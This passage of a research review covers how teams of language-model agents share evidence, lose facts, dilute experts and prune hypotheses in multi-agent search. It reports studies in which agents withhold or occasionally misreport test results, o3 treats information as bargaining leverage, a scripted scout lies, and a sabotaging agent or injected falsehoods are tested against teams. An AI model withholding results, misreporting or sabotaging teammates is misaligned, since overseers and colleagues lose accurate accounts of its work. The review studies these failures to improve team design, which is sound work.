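Sharing helped managers find the best group sooner when there was one, by about 170 rounds for the programs. When all groups were equal, Gao and Bai detected no benefit from sharing in the programs' results, but sharing made hiring much less even. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while those that worked alone hired 5% to 15% from each group. The rows are not directly comparable because the number of rounds differed. GPT-4o is also generations old, and it received a summary of each group's results because it is poor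 at working out probabilities from raw numbers.

Early luck is enough to cause this. Suppose every group succeeds half the time and each manager first tries a different one. A manager with no prior opinion will estimate a group's success rate at two thirds after one success and one third after one failure. Managers who work alone form different favourites, so their hires stay spread across the groups, but managers who share results all favour the same lucky groups and avoid the same unlucky ones. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models a similar problem in the labour market, where nobody gathers the evidence that would correct a low opinion of the minority while firms hire only from the majority.

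Sharing evidence normally remedies information cascades, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews. In the hiring experiment, managers shared all their evidence and still converged, because their choices determined what evidence they would collect next. In the same way, one unlucky early test could lead a team of agents trying several approaches to abandon a good one, even if every agent reported its results accurately.

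This kind of lock-in is hard to remove because the behavior that causes it, acting on early results and giving up on the alternatives, is also how sharing helps managers find the best group faster. But after a few hires, a better group and a luckier one can have the same record. Any rule that makes managers keep trying other groups protects them from being misled by luck, but it wastes hires when the leading group really is the best.

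For example, suppose the best group succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine average 50%. If managers who already know this choose a group at random for one hire in ten, 9% of their hires will come from the other nine groups, where the success rate is 40 percentage points lower on average. Their overall success rate falls from 90% to 86.4%, a relative loss of 4%, nearly as much as the GPT-4o agents gained from sharing. In Gao and Bai's simulations, exploring more and starting with more optimistic estimates each reduced the concentration of hires, but neither eliminated it.

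The loss would be smaller if managers explored widely at first and less as evidence accumulated. They could also work alone between exchanges, like the human puzzle-solvers who did well when they saw each other's solutions only every third round. Gao and Bai's manuscript compares only constant sharing with no sharing, so it does not show how much sharing would be best.

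## Teams whose members each hold part of the facts

Most of the failures described so far came from agents that paid too much attention to each other. A team can also fail because its members share too little, or pay too little attention to what others share. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s using hidden profiles, which are tasks where a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that different members hold.

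Suppose three agents are choosing a fridge for a clinic's vaccines and every fact counts equally. All three know that fridge A is cheaper and can arrive sooner. Each also knows one advantage of fridge B that the others don't. One knows that it stays cold longer in a power cut, another that it has a louder alarm, and the third that it has a longer warranty. Each agent sees two facts for A and one for B, so it prefers A, even though all the facts together favour B by three to two.

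The independent baseline cannot solve this, because all three agents vote for A and even a perfect verifier would have no right answer to choose. Discussion may not solve it either. If every agent lists everything it knows, the group reads six statements in favour of A and three in favour of B, although the six only repeat two facts.

### Agents that keep facts to themselves

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude models on hidden profiles. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 runs. With Claude Mythos 5, which is close to the current frontier, the right option won a majority of at least three votes in about 85% of runs. With the other models, it did so in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would reach that majority 31% of the time, so the other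 models did little better than chance, and some did worse. A single agent that held every fact was right almost every time.

An earlier benchmark, HiddenBench, gave similar results. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested 15 models on the benchmark's 65 tasks, which first appeared in 2025. After discussion, agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. All 15 models are now generations old. On three of the tasks, groups of people did better than groups of GPT-4.1 agents (38.5% against 23.3%), even though people did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts (60.4% against 73.3%).

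Anthropic's figures don't show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or mentioned them and were ignored. Li and colleagues looked into this with GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks:

| Condition | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Prompt says that agents may hold different information | 36.7% |
| Prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
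| Prompt tells one of the four agents to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The agents could use the facts once someone had stated them, but getting them stated was difficult. Telling agents to share everything solved less than half of the problem. One dissenter helped, but accuracy fell back to 34.2% with two and 24.2% with three. With full disclosure, teams scored higher than the 73.3% that single agents reached with all the facts. This suggests that discussion can help once everyone has the facts, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

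*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of their private facts agents share. Groups discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, and a separate copy of the same model then read each transcript and made the decision. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a text search found only 1.7% of private facts stated in full. The search would miss many paraphrases, but the transcripts were clearly of little use. The model was right 25.6% of the time after reading a transcript, 35.9% after reading nothing and 89.7% after reading all the facts. In tests with two small models from 2024, asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised accuracy by 30.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B but made no detectable difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

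The remedy for poor cooperation depends on its cause. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight frontier models on teamwork in which an agent lost nothing by helping a teammate. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. Small rewards for sharing helped models that had the skill but did not use it.

### Asking for what nobody has said

A system can also ask agents for their private facts during the discussion. The controller in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) does this. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each answer. The controller uses these reports, along with estimates of how much the last message repeated and how much it added, to decide what to ask next. It may ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact no one has mentioned, or ask the agent that disagrees most to explain its view or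 challenge the leading answer.

On HiddenBench, the simplest version of the controller averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents just took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, rose from 43.1% to 100%. But the comparison favours the controller, which appears from the published scores to have been tested on only 45 of the 65 tasks, while the turn-taking groups were tested on all of them. The controller also uses much more computation, because it tries every possible question in each round before choosing one.

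The controller's sophisticated method of choosing among questions may matter less than the questions themselves. Accuracy stayed high when Babu and colleagues chose at random among the questions that had passed the controller's check. It fell most when they removed the request to the agent that had spoken least. A much simpler program that prompts each agent in turn for one unmentioned fact might produce much of the gain, but they do not report testing one.

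### When to believe a lone voice

Stating a fact doesn't help a team if the other members dismiss it. Making agents more willing to believe a colleague who contradicts the others could help, but that colleague may be wrong. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows the risk. In it, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts send it reports, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. No one warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but it can find out because the scouts observe overlapping parts of the world, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

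Anthropic describes the two failures as opposites in one respect, because the listener believes a bad source too easily and the members of the group don't believe a good one easily enough. More scepticism would help the listener discount the liar and might prevent some overrides, but it would also make the clinic's agents more likely to discount the one colleague who knows about the power cut. More trust would have the opposite effects. Anthropic concludes that trust has to be conditional, as it is in courts, which discount witnesses with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

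One possible condition is whether anyone else could have checked the claim. If two scouts saw the same route and contradict a third, that is evidence against the third. But when one agent says that fridge B stays cold in a power cut and the others know nothing about it, their silence is not evidence either way. An agent that discounts contradicted claims but not unconfirmed ones would do better in both experiments than one that trusts every claim equally. It could still be fooled by a liar that makes claims only about things no other agent can see.

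### Rare facts can mislead too

On the hidden profiles in HiddenBench, giving priority to facts that only one agent knows works well because the helpful facts are always private. When Imel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the private facts, it was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% when it had only the shared facts. In a real team, however, the fact that only one agent knows may be the misleading one.

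Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision tasks in which they could change which agent held each fact without changing the fact's wording. Some facts supported the right option. Others were true but favoured a wrong option, such as the perfect safety record of a supplier whose repairs were slow. The agents stated everything they knew in a scripted discussion. A program then cut the notes to fit a limit and passed them to the model that made the decision.

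In the usual hidden-profile arrangement, where the helpful facts are private and the misleading ones shared, keeping the rarest facts first gave 90% to 97% accuracy, depending on the model. When the helpful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, it gave 18% to 40%. Averaged over all arrangements, Qwen scored 64.0% when keeping the rarest facts, 64.5% with facts chosen at random, and 72.6% when keeping the facts most relevant to the decision. But misleading facts are relevant too, and in the hidden-profile arrangement, keeping the most relevant facts scored 20 to 32 points below keeping the rarest.

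The notes also listed which agents had stated each fact, and the models treated a longer list as stronger evidence. But all four agents had received the shared facts, so a longer list did not mean there was more independent evidence. In the usual arrangement, removing the lists raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. When the shared facts were the helpful ones, however, removing the lists lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. A shared log that shows how many agents support a claim should therefore also show whether they found it independently.

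### Sending a probability, the facts or a question

Agents often have too much evidence to send all of it, and a probability is the shortest summary. Chu and Shen set out when such a summary is enough. The agents' private observations have to be independent of each other once the answer and the shared evidence are known. In that case, for n agents,

odds from all the evidence = product of the agents' odds / (odds from the shared evidence alone)^(n − 1)

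The division corrects for the shared evidence, which every agent has already included in its own odds.

For example, suppose three agents have read the same inspection report, which puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1. Each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one does not, so the agents' odds are 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7. Multiplying them gives 63 to 1, or 98.4%, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Chu and Shen tested 32 patterns of readings like this one. With probabilities reported by Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, the formula gave the exact answer every time.

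The formula fails in the connector example, where each agent knows the type of one connector and can only give a 50% chance of a match. Multiplying the two agents' even odds gives even odds again. The observations aren't independent once the answer is known, because if the connectors match, either one's type reveals the other's.

In a harder version, the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The Qwen agents had reported their own probabilities exactly, so improving their confidence scores could not have corrected the 16 wrong answers.

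When message space is limited, agents have to choose which facts to send. Chu and Shen tested this with their earlier example, in which one agent holds a manual and another holds an error code. Messages could total only 64 tokens. When a program sent as much of the manual as would fit, it included the needed entry in only 29 of 100 cases. The team still answered 74 correctly, because each entry is a yes or a no and many guesses were right. When the agent with the code first asked for the entry it needed, the team answered all 100 correctly.

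Asking first was unnecessary when the whole manual could fit. With up to 64 entries in a compact code, sending everything at once worked just as well. With 1,024 entries, the compact manual still fit into a 256-token limit, but Qwen3.5-27B misread it in 3 of 25 cases. It made no mistakes when it could reason for longer. Asking first also gave correct answers in all 25 cases, but used about eight times as much computation as reading the full manual with the shorter reasoning.

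Agents also have to ask reliably. Gemma 4 E4B left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its team scored slightly lower when it was supposed to ask first (35 versus 37). All three models are small and much weaker than frontier models, so stronger agents may make this mistake less often.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Facts can also disappear after agents have stated them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this in discussions of 710 personal moral dilemmas and 1,044 news topics. They used GPT-5 to break the background to each issue into individual facts and mark those that could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting opinion of yes or no. After every round, a model checked which facts the agents' latest responses still contained.

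The table gives the share of important facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds in which every agent read every other:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

All three models lag behind those in use in December 2026. Much of the loss came from agents reading each other's messages. On the news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the important facts in discussion, but 19.2% when they wrote three rounds of responses without interacting.

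These figures probably overstate what was lost, because an agent that stops mentioning a fact may still be using it. Still, anyone who reads only the final responses gets a poor account. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would give a misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news topics. The researchers also tested groups on a separate set of moral cases, picking only those that a single model had judged correctly with the full background. Groups reached the wrong judgement in 19.2% of these cases, though selecting them this way made some of that decline inevitable.

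The agents' opinions converged as they lost facts. Wan and colleagues measured the diversity of opinion with stance entropy, which is highest when agents split evenly between yes and no. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions much more diverse, but they retained about as few facts as without that instruction. A team can therefore keep disagreeing while losing the facts that would help settle the disagreement.

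Teams that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the important facts about news, compared with 35.7% for teams that mixed three OpenAI models. Teams that used only GPT-4.1, only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 retained 56.2% on average, so most of the improvement seems to come from including models that repeat more facts, rather than from diversity itself.

### Averaging away the expert

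When one member of a team knows far more than the rest, the others can hear everything it says and still give its judgement too little weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested this with a classic exercise in which a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by usefulness. One agent in each team received NASA's reasoning about the items. A ranking's error is the number of places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking, added up over all 15 items.

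The expert had an average error of about 15 when it worked alone, but its teams averaged 25.1. The error was still 25.4 when teams were told who the expert was and instructed to start from its ranking and avoid compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and a colleague replied by proposing a middle position. Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), as did larger teams, while teams that deferred more came closer to matching it. These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

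Naming the experts worked better on a hidden-profile task in which each of four agents held the private facts about one election candidate. Teams' error was on average 66% higher than that of an agent with all the facts when they did not know who knew what, and 17% higher when they did. The 17% difference could be due to chance. Agents may find it easier to accept a colleague's facts about one candidate than to adopt that colleague's whole ranking.

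Teams of newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also fell short on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The standard was demanding, since it counts a question as solved if any member answered it correctly, even by luck. The February 2026 version of the paper reports gaps of 8.1% to 37.6%, and its abstract attributes the largest to teams that knew who their expert was. However, the detailed results show that these gaps belong to teams that did not know, and they imply gaps of 3.8% to 24.7% for teams that did.

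The tendency to compromise may help protect teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's ranking hardly got worse. They suggest that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. However, each condition had only three runs. None of the teams included an expert, so the test does not show whether a team could follow an expert while resisting a saboteur.

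Wan and colleagues found much less resistance when they gave one agent invented information about a news story. The invented information appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1, which all the agents ran on, had identified all of these falsehoods when given the full article. The difference may lie in what the other agents could check. Any of these models could use general knowledge to doubt that a crew on the Moon should leave its oxygen behind, but only an agent that has the relevant part of the article can contradict a false claim about it.

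## Search by elimination, and how many neighbours each agent needs

Unlike a team in a hidden profile, a team doing a search doesn't start with all the facts it needs. Its agents have to find them by testing hypotheses, and many tests show only that a hypothesis is wrong. Such a result can still save a teammate a lot of work. In one run of *AgentFugue* (2026), a system whose agents can read each other's notes, three agents looked for the founding year of a nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai. One agent listed six shops with the evidence against each, and suggested looking for a shop that sold foreign cloth. It never identified the shop and gave a wrong year, but a teammate that read the list followed the suggestion and found the right year, 1853.

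An agent's neighbours are the teammates whose test results it receives. Having more neighbours gives an agent more results like these, but also more to read. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, calculated how many neighbours each agent needs before wrong hypotheses die out faster than they multiply. This threshold is called the critical communication degree.

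### Candidates, tests and four kinds of search

Suppose an online shop's checkout fails only for one combination of browser, payment method and delivery country. "The browser is Firefox" is a single claim about the cause, which Zheng and colleagues call a literal. A candidate is a set of literals that may be part of the answer, such as Firefox with card payment. A search runs in rounds:

1. Each agent tests one or more of its candidates with a verifier, which reports whether they fit the answer.
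2. The agent receives the results of its neighbours' tests.
3. It prunes its list by deleting every candidate that the results rule out.
4. Each remaining candidate branches into several longer ones, each with one more literal.

Branching makes early mistakes expensive. If every candidate branches in two, a wrong one that nobody refutes becomes two in the next round, then four, then eight. How much one agent's results help another depends on the kind of search:

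- **Needle:** finding which of a thousand keys opens a door. Ruling out one key reveals nothing about the others, so messages only stop people from trying the same key twice.
- **Chain:** a treasure hunt in which each clue leads to the next. Extra searchers don't help, because nobody can start on the fifth clue before someone has solved the fourth.
- **Hierarchical:** finding a lost phone by working out the building, then the floor, then the room. Ruling out a room in the library is no use to someone searching the gym.
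- **Factorizable:** finding the cause of the checkout fault. If one agent shows that Firefox is not part of the cause, every agent can delete all its candidates that include Firefox, whatever payment method or country they contain.

The first two kinds have no branching, so wrong candidates cannot multiply. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the critical degree for needle searches at zero. For chains, it is zero if there are enough rounds to finish and infinite if there are not.

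### When wrong hypotheses die out

Take one wrong candidate on one agent's list. Let q be the probability that a single test by a neighbour rules it out, and m the number of tests each agent runs per round. The candidate survives one neighbour's results with probability 1 − m × q. If the agent has d neighbours that choose their tests independently, the candidate survives all their results with probability (1 − m × q)^d. Each survivor then branches into b new candidates, so in each round the number of wrong candidates is multiplied by

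growth factor = b × (1 − m × q)^d

This works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Wrong candidates multiply if it is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The "absorbing state" in the paper's title is a physics term for a state a system cannot leave, here a search with no wrong candidates left. This threshold is a number of neighbours, unlike Fukushima's tipping point, which is a share of correct agents.

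The value of q changes as candidates grow, so the growth factors of successive rounds have to be multiplied together. The critical degree is the d that makes their product exactly 1. If the full answer has T literals, taking logarithms gives

critical degree = (T − 1) × ln b / [sum of −ln(1 − m × q) for candidates of 1 to T − 1 literals]

In the simplest task that Zheng and colleagues tested, the answer consists of 4 literals from a pool of 16, each agent runs one test per round, and candidates branch in two. A random test has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a candidate with one literal, 2 in 16 for two literals and 3 in 16 for three. The numerator of the fraction is 3 × ln 2, or 2.08, and the denominator is −ln(15/16) − ln(14/16) − ln(13/16), or 0.406, so the critical degree is about 5.1. A common shortcut, accurate when x is small, replaces −ln(1 − x) with x, which changes the denominator to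 6/16 and the critical degree to about 5.5.

With no neighbours, the number of wrong candidates would grow eightfold over the search. With five neighbours it would grow by 5%, and with six it would fall by 30%. The chance of success rises gradually as neighbours are added. In simulations with 80 rule-based agents, Zheng and colleagues found that the rise in the success rate became steeper as they increased the depth from three literals to eight.

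At the critical degree, the search ends with about as many wrong candidates as it began with, so an agent that then picked one at random would usually be wrong. A team needs more neighbours per agent than this, or more tests, to be reasonably sure of finding the answer.

### Why depth matters

Searching for a longer answer makes communication less effective in hierarchical tasks and more effective in factorizable ones. The table applies the same formula to both, with one test per round, branching in two and, for the factorizable task, a pool of 16 literals:

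| Literals in the answer | Critical degree, hierarchical | Critical degree, factorizable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

In a hierarchical search, the agents spread out over more and more branches. A neighbour's test has a 1 in 2 chance of applying to a given candidate after one question, 1 in 4 after two and 1 in 8 after three. These chances add up to less than 1 however long the search goes on, but the number of candidates doubles with each level. Each extra level therefore adds a little over half a neighbour to the number each agent needs. In a team of 40, an agent that heard from all 39 others would still not have enough neighbours beyond a depth of about 70.

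In a factorizable search, a longer candidate contains more literals, and a neighbour could refute any one of them. Each added literal raises the chance that a test applies to the candidate, from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16 and so on. The rate of branching stays the same, so fewer neighbours can keep up with it.

A larger pool of literals would raise the factorizable figures, so the two columns don't show that one kind of task needs less communication in general. The prediction for hierarchical tasks remains untested because Zheng and colleagues ran experiments only on factorizable ones.

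### Agents that follow the rules, and agents that don't

The experiments used teams of 40 agents. Each agent started with eight candidates and had a budget of one test per round, and candidates branched in two. There were three tasks:

- **Toy task:** find the 4 correct literals in a pool of 16.
- **TCAS:** find the combination of six settings that makes a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance program fail. If the program passes with a given set of inputs, every combination contained in those inputs is ruled out. If it fails, the test does not show which settings were responsible.
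- **Physics:** find which 4 of 16 possible terms, such as friction or a periodic push, belong in an object's equation of motion. A test reveals whether one term belongs.

Simple rule-based programs that shared every result behaved much as the theory predicted. Zheng and colleagues measured the match with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when every measured value equals its prediction. It was 0.93 on variants of the toy task, 0.97 on TCAS and 0.94 on physics. On average, the physics programs needed 17% more neighbours than predicted.

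The language-model agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-5.4 nano or GPT-6 Luna. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* lists Luna as the cheapest model in a family that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, so it is recent but far from the strongest. The other three are older small models.

Zheng and colleagues compared three communication policies. Under the first, a program automatically sent every true test result to the agent's neighbours. Under the other two, agents chose which neighbours to tell and what to say, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to withhold or misreport results. One of these policies told agents to maximise the team's performance and the other their own. The table shows the measured critical degrees:

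| Task and model | Automatic reports | Free reports, team goal | Free reports, individual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy (theory: 6.1), Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Toy, Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Toy, GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Toy, GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| TCAS (theory: 10.9), Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| TCAS, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.9 | 29.2 | 27.3 |
| TCAS, GPT-5.4 nano | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
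| TCAS, GPT-6 Luna | 10.1 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Physics (theory: 6.1), Qwen3.5-4B | 8.8 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Physics, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.3 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Physics, GPT-5.4 nano | 11.0 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Physics, GPT-6 Luna | 8.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The theoretical value for the toy task is 6.1 here, not 5.1, apparently because it omits pruning in the first round, when agents have not yet received any messages. Without the term for first-round pruning, the formula gives both 6.1 and 10.9. The 10.9 is also based on 46 literals for TCAS, but the settings listed in the paper's appendix add up to 44, which would lower it to 10.4.

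The measured critical degrees are approximate. Zheng and colleagues tested teams whose agents each had 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 neighbours, on six versions of each task, and estimated the values in between. A critical degree of 6.5 is therefore an estimate based on teams with 0 and 8 neighbours per agent. For Qwen3.5-9B on TCAS with free reports and a team goal, the 95% confidence interval for the critical degree is 23.6 to 37.3.

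Even so, some differences are too large to be noise. With automatic reports, the agents needed about as many neighbours as the theory predicts on the toy task and TCAS, but clearly more on physics. When they could choose what to report, the Qwen agents needed far more neighbours on every task. No model needed clearly fewer neighbours than the theory predicts, although a capable agent could in principle choose better tests than a program that picks them at random.

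### Leaving out the negative results

Agents that controlled their own messages rarely lied. Misreported outcomes made up at most 1.2% of reports from the Qwen models and none of Luna's. Omission was much more common, as these figures for agents with a team goal show:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results passed on | 66.1% | 49.8% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
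| Negative results passed on | 51.5% | 36.1% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

Three of the four models withheld negative results more often than positive ones, while the fourth, Luna, treated both alike. Four models are too few to tell whether this bias disappears as models improve.

A rough calculation suggests that unreported negative results explain most of the extra neighbours the Qwen agents needed. If agents pass on only half of their negative results, two neighbours are worth about as much as one that reports everything. On the toy task, dividing Qwen3.5-4B's critical degree with automatic reports by 0.515, the share of negative results it passed on, gives 12.7, and the measured value was 12.8. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same calculation gives 18.4, and the measured value was 16.0. On the other two tasks, it predicts larger increases than those measured, perhaps because the reporting rates are averages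 over all three tasks.

The reason agents withhold results is less clear. The Qwen agents passed on about the same share of negative results whether they were working for the team or for themselves, so selfishness probably doesn't explain why they withheld the rest. Other models do withhold information strategically. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* examined agents' private reasoning and found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, often described information as leverage or a bargaining position, although the task involved no trade.

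Human scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished because writing them up takes time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AI scientists could report such results quickly and easily. But the Qwen agents left out about half or more of their negative results even though they only had to send short records, so making results easy to report may not be enough. Agents were more forthcoming in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where they began their research papers with marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results.

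Omissions are also easy to miss, because someone reading a transcript can see a bad argument but may not notice a test result that an agent never mentioned. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributed only 29 of 456 records of failed communication to poor information sharing. The simplest remedy for omissions is to have a program send the results, as in the first policy, so that the agent doesn't choose what to share.

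### Everyone running the same test

Automatic reports can't prevent agents from running the same tests. If two neighbours test the same literal, the second result adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often chose overlapping tests and tended to add already confirmed literals to candidates, while leaving earlier wrong literals untested.

In the theory, crowding is most extreme when all agents extend the same candidate. They then share every earlier literal and test only the newest one, so a neighbour's test has about a 1 in 16 chance of ruling out a wrong candidate, however long the candidate is. By the shortcut formula, this raises the critical degree for the toy and physics tasks from 5.5 to 11.1. All four models' results on physics with automatic reports fall between these two figures, which fits partial crowding but does not prove it.

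More reasoning made the crowding worse. When Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort through five settings, agents converged on the most informative tests, and the average number of different literals they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on TCAS and from 14.2 to 8.8 on physics. The critical degree stayed about the same or rose.

But agents with higher reasoning effort were at least as likely to complete the search, and often more likely on physics. The critical degree counts wrong candidates, not solved tasks, so this evidence doesn't justify reducing reasoning effort when a developer wants the answer. It would make more sense to keep the reasoning effort high and have a coordinator assign different tests to different agents, which Zheng and colleagues did not try.

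Making the models' choices more random can also spread the tests out. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 noticeably increased the number of neighbours that GPT-5.4 nano needed on the physics task, but made little difference to most other combinations of model and task. The researchers suggest that some terms, such as friction, are obvious guesses from an object's motion, so agents run at low temperature all start with them.

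### When a refutation is false

The theory assumes that agents choose tests randomly and independently, use their whole testing budget and believe only true results. It also ignores pruning by an agent's own tests, which is reasonable only if the agent has many more candidates than it can test. Finally, it assumes that testing any literal in a wrong candidate eliminates that candidate, but confirming a true literal does not. Wrong candidates that are mostly true, such as those with three true literals and one false one, are therefore the hardest to eliminate.

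The most important assumption is that the verifier is truthful. If it wrongly accepts a candidate, a later test can still remove that candidate, but if it wrongly refutes part of the answer, agents delete the right candidate, and in the toy task they never generate a refuted literal again. An agent with no wrong candidates left may therefore have lost the right answer too.

When agents believe false refutations, having more neighbours makes them more likely to lose the right answer. Suppose that in the toy task the verifier wrongly refutes 5% of the true literals it tests, and agents believe every refutation. A quarter of the literals are true, so each result has a 1.25% chance of being a false refutation. Over three rounds, an agent with no neighbours sees three results and has a 4% chance of losing the right answer. With six neighbours, it sees 21 results and the chance is 23%. With all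 39 other agents as neighbours, it sees 120 results and the chance is 78%.

In the fully connected team, every agent sees the same 120 results, so they lose the answer together. With six neighbours each, about three quarters of the agents would still have it, and the task needs only one agent to succeed. This is a reason to keep the number of neighbours only a little above the critical degree when the verifier is imperfect.

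Error rates of 5% and higher are realistic when a language model is the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites one verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers to maths problems and another that rejected 39.2% of correct responses in a different test. At an error rate of 16.2%, an agent with six neighbours would lose the right answer 58% of the time in the example above.

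False refutations often come from failures in the checking process rather than mistaken judgements. In *HALLMARK* (2026), models checking citations with up to five database lookups wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of valid ones, mainly because they treated a missing entry in any one database as evidence of a fake. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a team of agents working on an open problem in coding theory, in which three models had to approve each proof. In 10 of 12 checks, one of them returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection. Another model rejected all 12 proofs, but the errors would have blocked a correct proof too. Xu and colleagues recommend recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected".

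Repeating a test helps if its errors are independent. If agents delete a literal only after two separate refutations, a 5% error rate per test falls to 0.25% per pair of tests, though agents need more tests to remove the wrong literals. But repetition is useless if the verifier is broken. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of the false rejections by verifiers written by language models came from verifiers that rejected everything. Running a verifier once on an answer known to be right, where one is available, would catch this fault before any false rejections reached neighbours.

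Agents that later read a false refutation are unlikely to catch it unless they have other evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 5, to answer questions using only a shared memory. When the memory contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the models repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of tests.

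A refutation is easier to check and reverse if the message says what the agent tested. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) keeps the observed result separate from its interpretation, the conditions tested and the remaining uncertainty. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate agent to record whether the method failed or only its implementation. An agent that receives "Firefox is ruled out" can then see that its teammate tested only one version, and keep the other versions on its list.

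## Teams that share measured results in a common log

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents that could read everything their teammates wrote down clearly beat independent agents on several hard tasks. The debate experiments suggest that this much sharing should make agents think alike and do no better than a vote. Unlike the debaters, these agents could test their ideas with a verifier while they worked, and they posted the scores next to the ideas.

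### Rules for the log

All the agents in a team run the same model and receive the same prompt. Each has its own context and private working folder, but they share a set of files to which they can add entries. The prompt gives them these rules:

1. **Claim a slot.** Agents race to create numbered folders. The operating system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents hold the same slot.
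2. **Pick a distinct approach.** Each agent writes down its approach and what it will deliberately not assume, then reads the other entries. If a lower-numbered slot already has that approach, the agent must change its own.
3. **Score every attempt** with the task's own feedback, and add the result to a common score log.
4. **Post findings with evidence,** label weak claims as weak, and record failures in a separate file. Agents should spend part of their effort trying to refute the leading idea or their own.
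5. **Be slow to adopt.** An agent keeps its approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured, reproduced result, its own is blocked, or time is running out. Even then, it keeps one real difference, such as a parameter.
6. **Change direction when stuck.** After three attempts in a row without improvement, an agent switches to a structurally different approach that no active teammate is using.

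Software enforces only the slot numbers. Two agents with different slots can still work on the same idea if one ignores the second rule. Park and colleagues did not test teams with any of the rules removed, so their results apply to all the rules together.

### Games without instructions

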